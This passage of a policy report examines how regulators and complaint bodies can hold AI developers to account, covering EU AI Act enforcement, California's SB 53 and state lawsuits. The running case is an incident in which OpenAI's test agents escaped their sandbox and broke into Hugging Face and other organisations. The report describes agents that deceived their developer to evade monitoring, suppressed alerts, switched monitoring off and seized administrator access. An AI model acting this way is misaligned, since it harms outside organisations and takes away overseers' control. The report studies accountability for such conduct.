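Speed would remain a weakness. The Scottish case took ten months, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for less than three days. The board has been able to issue faster decisions since February 2023, but no complaints body would have stopped the break-in. Such a body could have examined afterwards why OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, a question outside the terms of METR's review.

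Kevin Frazier, who hosted the podcast with Klonick, doubts that any board would have the knowledge to judge decisions as large as whether to build an agent that could replace thousands of workers. Yoshino answers that an AI body should adopt the Oversight Board's structure of independent members, outside standards and published reasons. That answers only part of the objection, because an AI body would need engineers and security specialists as well as lawyers, and many people with the right experience work for the developers or hope to.

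The most damaging criticism is that such a body makes a company look accountable without making it accountable. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board "exists at the whim of its creator" and that its case decisions look like court rulings but technically bind no one. Yoshino says Meta has always obeyed the binding decisions, which seems to be true, but the 2026 funding dispute showed how much still depends on Meta's willingness.

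Yoshino also says there is no evidence that the board has acted as a "heat shield" by protecting Meta from regulation. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, when the board was already at work. The United States has passed no comparable law, and it is hard to know whether the board affected that.

Developers may not want a complaints body until they need one to repair their reputations. Klonick spoke to people at TikTok and YouTube who had considered oversight boards and decided that their companies, unlike Meta, were not in enough trouble. Yoshino expects AI developers to wait for a crisis too. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to bring in more assessors, but a company like Hugging Face cannot require any of them to open a case.

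## The EU AI Act: who may complain and what the Commission may order

The European Commission can make a developer hand over documents and open its models to inspection, and can fine one that refuses. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Neither Meta's Oversight Board nor the World Bank's Inspection Panel has powers this extensive.

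Under the Act, only businesses that build products on general-purpose AI models have a formal right to complain that a developer has broken the rules on those models, and even they cannot make the Commission investigate.

### The rules for models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Article 53 of the Act requires developers to document these models, give certain information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

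Article 55 applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These risks include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

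These rules cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce them, and it delegates this work to its AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

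### From a question to a fine

Most cases will probably start with technical dialogue between the European Commission and the developer. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls this dialogue a "first tool of choice" and expects to use its formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue may fix a problem faster than a legal dispute would, but a firm in Hugging Face's position does not take part in it.

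The Commission may then request information under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say.

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission must adopt a binding decision, which the company can challenge in court. The AI Act makes this distinction less clearly. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply" the information, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply. A developer that ignored a simple request might argue that the title made it look optional, but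 would be taking a considerable risk.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to show whether the company has complied, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission uses a binding decision to get access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand the source code, the model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

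That is much more than OpenAI has agreed to give its embedded assessors. But the provision covers models and computer systems, not conversations with staff, which METR found useful in its review.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with OpenAI, so some of the people who know its systems best may be difficult to appoint. Doing the work alone would not be easy for the Commission either. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

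If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54. It can also require new safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can tell the developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these instructions "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply.

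The Commission can directly require compliance with some of the Act's rules, but not with Article 55. If OpenAI's documents showed that its test environments were too weak, the Commission could fine the company for failing to reduce the risk, but it would probably have to evaluate a model before it could order particular safeguards. OpenAI could shorten the process by offering to make changes. The Commission can make such an offer binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company doesn't do what it promised.

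Taking a model off the market would be an odd response to an accident in a test, because European customers would lose access while OpenAI could keep testing the model in the United States.

The Commission can also order temporary measures before it finishes investigating, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight suggests a breach. It can give the order itself, and the developer would have to go to court to overturn it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the US government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model.

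### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

The percentage determines OpenAI's maximum fine. Press reports put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, 3% of which is $390 million. That would be the most the Commission could impose in 2026, if "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in competition law. A decision in 2027 would use turnover for 2026, which is likely to be much higher. But $390 million is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's value when it restructured in October 2025. A large developer might fear the fine less than an order to withdraw a model.

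The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. None of the money would go to Hugging Face. The Act lets the Commission punish and correct a developer but provides no compensation for the developer's victims.

### How the Code of Practice changes a safety framework

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of that detail in its safety and security chapter. Signing the code is voluntary. Most of the relevant developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and convince the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

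A company that signs the safety chapter has to write a safety framework that explains which risks it will assess, how it will decide whether they are acceptable, what safeguards it will use and who is responsible for them. It then gives the AI Office the framework and, for each new model, a report on how it has applied the framework. The public may see only a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

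The AI Office can compare a company's framework with its report. If the company commits to a test in the framework but gives no result in the report, the Office can demand an explanation under Article 91. Article 89 lets the Office monitor whether companies follow the Code, and the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

The Act gives a regulator a role that the companies' own frameworks give to no outsider. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the Responsible Scaling Policy means. The AI Office does not have to accept the officer's reading when it judges whether Anthropic has met its duties under the Act. The Office could ask for Anthropic's evidence about the Claude model that worried the biologist, and could test the model. The biologist could suggest this in a letter but could not compel the Office to do it.

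Breaking one of the Code's commitments does not automatically breach the Act, because a company can try to show that it met Article 55 in another way. Developers also choose their own thresholds, although they have to justify them. If a company's framework is vague, the Commission may have to argue that the company's safeguards were inadequate rather than point to a broken promise. The Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will affect whether developers take the Code seriously or treat it as a "voluntary gesture".

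The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026. If the break-in counts as such a breach, OpenAI's first report was due by about 25 July. OpenAI would send the report to the authorities, and the Code would not require it to send Hugging Face a copy.

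### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

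Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described some of the questions in October. They concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. She did not name the companies that received the questions.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The cases involved the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had already given documents to the AI Office voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office considered the documents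 insufficient and sent formal requests.

If OpenAI had refused to fill the gaps in METR's transcripts, METR could only have noted the refusal in its report, whereas the Commission can fine a company for such a refusal.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026).

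Opening formal proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine. It can demand documents or evaluate a model before opening them, so a delay until January would not necessarily stop its inquiries.

### Whether the Act reaches internal tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Commission has no authority over either incident because both happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin reports that some lawyers think these provisions put the tests outside the Commission's authority.

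The exemption is useful because researchers would find it hard to try anything new if every experiment had to meet the rules for a finished product. But if it covers tests like OpenAI's, the Commission cannot deal with a stage of development in which agents have already harmed other companies. Hugging Face had to rebuild part of its systems, and that harm did not depend on whether the model responsible was on sale.

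The Commission can also make a reasonable argument from the Act. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act ignored everything a company did before release. Virkkunen also said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

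The two readings may conflict less than they seem to. A company that sells a model in the EU could be responsible for how it managed risks during that model's development, even if the Act does not cover an experimental model that never goes on sale. The Commission would then need to know which models were involved in each incident and whether their developers had released them in Europe. If an agent ran on a model that was already on the market, the company would find it much harder to rely on the exemption.

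The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, by which the Act means trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the real world, but OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside a closed environment, so this exception may not help the Commission.

OpenAI could also argue in its defence that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the power to impose fines took effect on 2 August. The duties in Article 55 already applied in July, but European courts are generally reluctant to allow a penalty that was not available when the conduct took place. This defence would be weaker if the Commission found that the same failings continued after 2 August, and it would not cover a misleading answer to one of the autumn's requests.

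### Who may complain

Under the AI Act, who can complain depends largely on whether the complaint is about an AI system or the model inside it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains one or more of OpenAI's models.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises AI systems. The authority must take complaints "into account" in its work, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. This does not give the complainant a right to an investigation.

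The AI Office handles these complaints when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and its model. For example, a user who thought ChatGPT was producing images without the required machine-readable marks could complain to the Office. The Office also handles complaints about AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities deal with most other systems, but several EU countries have not yet appointed theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

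The European Commission's complaint form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set the rules for general-purpose AI models. Someone who believes that OpenAI failed to assess the danger of an escape therefore can't use the form.

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain that a developer has broken those rules. Downstream providers are businesses whose AI systems contain a general-purpose model. They must describe the facts, identify the rule they think the developer has broken and explain why. They must also show that they qualify as downstream providers, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

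This limit makes sense for some of the rules. For example, a business that builds a medical assistant on Claude needs Anthropic's technical documentation and will notice if it is missing. The limit makes less sense for the rules on systemic risk, because a cyberattack or a biological weapon could harm people who have never used an AI product.

Hugging Face would probably qualify if it offered an AI system that contained an OpenAI model. Article 89 does not say that the complaint must concern the complainant's own product, so the company could then try to complain about the break-in. If it only stored other developers' models or bought OpenAI's services for its staff, it probably could not complain, even though the agents had broken into its systems.

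Complaining also carries a commercial risk. Downstream providers must give their names, and the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it. The developer can get access to the file when it defends itself, as the advertising news site PPC Land points out. A start-up that depends on Claude may put up with missing documents rather than accuse its supplier of breaking the law.

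| Route to the AI Office | Who can use it | Subject | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone | AI systems that the Office supervises | The Office takes it into account |
| Complaint under Article 89 | Downstream providers | Rules for general-purpose models | The Office examines it |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a company | Violations involving systems or models | The Office can ask questions through a secure inbox |
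| Alert from the scientific panel | The panel's independent experts | Risks from general-purpose models | The Office decides within two weeks whether to act |

### Whistleblowers and scientists

The whistleblower tool is the only one of the Commission's three reporting channels that accepts anonymous reports. Employees can send documents in any EU language, answer follow-up questions and check on progress without giving their names. Someone like the three employees OpenAI dismissed could use it to report a violation to a regulator with power over the company.

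Anonymity has practical limits. If only five engineers knew about a failed test, their employer might work out which of them had reported it. European employment protections might also do little for an engineer dismissed in California. Outside evaluators such as METR's staff may count as professionally connected to a developer and so be able to use the tool, but their confidentiality agreements might make them hesitate.

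The biologist would have a better chance with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert". The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. An alert is one of the recognised reasons for evaluating a model under Article 92. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

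The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists several members who know the developers well, including Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. A well-documented letter from the biologist might interest such members. But nobody outside the panel can require it to issue an alert, and the AI Office may decide that no action is necessary.

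### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives individuals a right to have certain AI-assisted decisions explained, and they can use it without the Commission. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and rejects one largely because of the ranking. If the decision significantly affects the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services.

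The right formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical use yet. It applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until then, an employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards and official guidance were late.

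The applicant's request would go to the employer, which the Act calls the deployer. OpenAI would not have to explain anything to the applicant, even if the employer's system ran on an OpenAI model. An explanation might help the applicant challenge the rejection, but Article 86 does not require the employer to reconsider.

### When the Commission does nothing

A developer facing a fine has strong procedural rights. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally examine the full file under confidentiality rules. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also act within a set period, normally five years from the conduct, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings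 Implementing Act* (2026) sets out.

These protections are reasonable when a company may have to pay hundreds of millions of euros. Complainants face no penalty, so they do not need all the same rights. But they may need a decision before they can protect themselves from further harm, and the Act does little to help them get one.

If the Commission opens proceedings because of a downstream provider's complaint, it must let the provider give its views before closing them without a fine. The rules do not provide the same opportunity if the Commission never opens proceedings. The AI Office promises to tell complainants when a complaint is ineligible or outside its remit, but it sets no deadline for dealing with other complaints.

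Complainants have stronger rights under EU competition and data protection law. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), an EU court held that the Commission had to examine each competition complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, though it did not have to investigate every one. The complainant could challenge a rejection in court. Under the GDPR, people can take a data protection authority to court if it fails to update them on their complaint within three months.

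A downstream provider might persuade a court to apply competition law principles to the AI Act. It could argue that a right to complain means little if the Commission can leave the complaint unanswered. The Commission could reply that the Act deliberately gives it discretion, and that a small office has to choose its cases. Even if the provider won, the court would probably order the Commission to consider the complaint properly rather than to fine the developer.

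People outside that group would have a harder time, because EU courts generally require private parties to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. Someone worried about a risk to the whole public is unlikely to meet that test. EU residents who think the Commission has handled their correspondence badly can more easily complain to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman can investigate the Commission and recommend that it respond, but cannot order it to open a case or make OpenAI answer.

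## California and other public enforcers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. State attorneys general, whom voters elect in most states, have put the most legal pressure on developers, because they can demand documents and sue on the public's behalf. Since January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also been able to enforce SB 53, a law written for developers of the most advanced models. But when Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in November, he relied mainly on general laws much older than the company.

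### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each of these large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could therefore meet the requirement to describe its use of outside evaluators by promising to consult them "where appropriate", which would leave a court very little to enforce.

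Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic therefore needed no one's permission to drop its unilateral promise to pause.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also give people a way to contact it. The biologist worried about a Claude model could use this contact point, but the law does not require Anthropic to reply.

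Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the public cannot see these summaries.

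### Why the Hugging Face incident probably went unreported

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow, mostly covering incidents that kill or injure people and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Catastrophic risk has high casualty and damage thresholds, which Anthropic copied into its draft bill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

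The second reason is weaker than the first. The exclusion applies when a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. California could argue that the definition covers agents that deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring. But it would also have to show that the agents materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

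OpenAI made a disclosure in early October that comes closer to the definition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of these reports, but without naming companies.

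Anyone, including a firm in Hugging Face's position, may report an incident to the office. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work wasn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill and signed this one only after Wiener softened it. Newsom might not have signed a bill with a stricter reporting duty.

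### A fine of up to $1 million

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

OpenAI took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes in 2025. Under the EU AI Act, it could face a fine of hundreds of millions. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, and the total fine would be much larger if a court counted each day or each model separately. A ruling that a company had broken its own safety rules could hurt it more than the fine.

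The penalty clause does not mention injunctions. If Bonta wanted a court to make a company follow its framework, he would probably have to combine SB 53 with another law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and was treating it as the first of its models to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and OpenAI had released the model without them.

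OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous but was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project based its allegation against OpenAI on a possible mismatch between two documents the company had published, so it did not need an inside source. Before 2026 the allegation would have been that OpenAI broke a promise, but under SB 53 it was that OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 also lets a court, rather than the company, decide what an ambiguous framework means, but only if the attorney general brings a case. Even then, a judge might be reluctant to punish OpenAI for following a reasonable reading of a badly written rule.

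The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and the main press accounts of its November lawsuit do not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 does not entitle the Midas Project to a decision or to an explanation of why there isn't one, and the group cannot sue OpenAI for the penalty.

### What employees can do

Employees have stronger rights. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone within the company with the power to address them. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

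An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue without waiting for the attorney general. For example, if the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order temporary protection during the case and make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

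These rights belong only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect staff who report to outside evaluators, so it would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same model. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. This shorter deadline would help the authorities respond to an attack still under way. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

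### Sixteen states ask questions

Fifteen other attorneys general acted on the Hugging Face incident before California did. In a letter to Sam Altman dated 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they said they believed OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including staff concerns about safeguards and any notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves.

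They also asked OpenAI to stop all tests that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. This is close to what a firm in Hugging Face's position might want, but the letter was a request that OpenAI could legally refuse. The part about documents had more legal force, because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects to be sued.

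Alabama, one of the fifteen, followed up with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, the day after OpenAI signed the White House accord. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a broad inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

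The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI sent only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta also complained that the company had not given details of dozens of other incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

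This is one side's account, and the state sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena. Companies often answer large demands in batches, after their lawyers check each document. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so.

### How a court can enforce a subpoena

If a company ignores a subpoena, the attorney general has to ask a court to order it to comply, because he cannot punish the company himself. The company can object that the demand is too vague, that the material is irrelevant or that it consists of confidential legal advice. California's courts generally enforce an investigative subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate, has described what it wants clearly enough and is asking for reasonably relevant material. The agency does not have to prove first that the company did anything wrong.

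A company that disobeys the court's order can be held in contempt. The usual maximum fine is $1,000 for each act of contempt, which is negligible for OpenAI, but a judge can also jail a responsible person until they comply.

An incomplete answer is harder to challenge than a refusal, because the state must show what is missing. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control in testing makes that easier, since Bonta can ask for the records of each one. The process can still be slow: Bonta's predecessor, Xavier Becerra, sent Facebook a subpoena about its privacy practices in June 2018 and was asking a San Francisco court to enforce his demands in November 2019.

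Suing OpenAI gave Bonta another way to get the evidence. Each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. If a company disobeys a judge's order to hand over evidence, the judge can fine it, treat a disputed fact as proved or, in extreme cases, decide the whole case against it. If OpenAI withheld its records of the decision to resume testing on 7 July, the judge could eventually accept California's version of what staff knew at the time, which would worry OpenAI far more than a $1,000 fine.

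Hugging Face might still learn little, because OpenAI can ask the judge to keep sensitive documents confidential, and if the case settles early, much of the evidence may never become public.

### What California alleges

Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI put models it knew were dangerous into a flawed test environment and did not supervise them properly.

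The complaint also describes problems beyond Hugging Face. Stanciuc reports that agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. Some agents that entered other organisations' systems reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Earlier incidents affected RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

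California's first claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or threatens a large part of the community. A court can order whoever is responsible for a nuisance to stop it and pay for dealing with it. The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like an injury to one company, so the state stresses the danger to everyone else. According to Boone, Bonta says OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

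Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. California's courts held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Two years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that the state had taken nuisance law too far. OpenAI could argue that it has fixed the faults that let the agents escape. California would then need evidence that a similar escape is still likely, and the obvious place to look for it would be the missing incident records.

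The second claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled users and the public about the safety of its testing. This claim does not depend on how many people the agents harmed, but the state must identify statements that were likely to deceive people. A general promise to take safety seriously may be too vague, while a specific claim that a test environment was isolated would be much better evidence if staff knew it was false.

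The state wants an injunction, an order to give up profits from the practices it challenges and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Penalties for 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count many violations in a single case under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a court counted a violation for every user who saw a misleading statement by OpenAI, the total could be very large, although a judge would also have to consider whether it was fair.

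None of the main press accounts of the complaint mentions a claim under SB 53 or OpenAI's 2025 promises to Bonta about its safety committee. Bonta could have good reasons for leaving out an SB 53 claim. The law's reporting duty probably did not cover the break-in, and OpenAI's framework might not contain a promise that the company clearly broke. SB 53 expressly preserves claims under other laws, so suing under older laws does not bypass it.

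Even if California wins everything it has asked for, the penalties will go to public funds. An injunction requiring better containment would protect Hugging Face from another attack, but the company has no say in what Bonta asks for or whether he settles.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

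The complaint about being singled out has some basis, since an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. But a company cannot usually defend itself by showing that others did the same thing, and OpenAI's incident was exceptionally large. It involved hundreds of agents and a server they had already misused in June.

Pusateri's point about transparency is stronger. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report on agents that disabled monitoring and a research report a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Developers watching this case may decide to publish less. The best answer is to make disclosure compulsory for all developers, but SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that much disclosure remains voluntary.

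### Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

On 1 June, before the Hugging Face incident, Florida sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells people. According to the Florida Attorney General, the complaint accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety and releasing a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it is safe. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT extensively and a gunman's alleged use of it before a mass shooting at Florida State University.

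The suit has ten counts, including negligence, public nuisance and violations of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It names Sam Altman personally and seeks damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Suing the chief executive as well as the company puts more pressure on the person who makes the decisions. But to hold Altman liable, the state will normally have to show that he directed or took part in the wrongdoing, not just that he ran the company.

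Florida has also been criminally investigating OpenAI since April. By November at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbots, according to Boone. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

These cases may help future users, but a family that wants compensation for a death generally has to bring its own lawsuit.

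### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2026 it sent demands for information to Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a demand begins an inquiry but does not accuse the company of breaking the law. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to order it to, much as California would.

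The FTC could examine whether the companies' statements about safety matched what they did. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering money for consumers directly through the courts. It often settles for an order requiring the company to change its conduct. Penalties for breaking such an order can be very large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order.

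| Law | Who can seek penalties | Penalty | Can a court order changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The penalty clause does not provide for it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation | Yes |
| Florida's deceptive practices act | Public enforcers | Up to $10,000 per violation in this case | Yes |
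| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC or the Justice Department | Usually none for a first deceptive practice | Yes |

### Elections and White House policy

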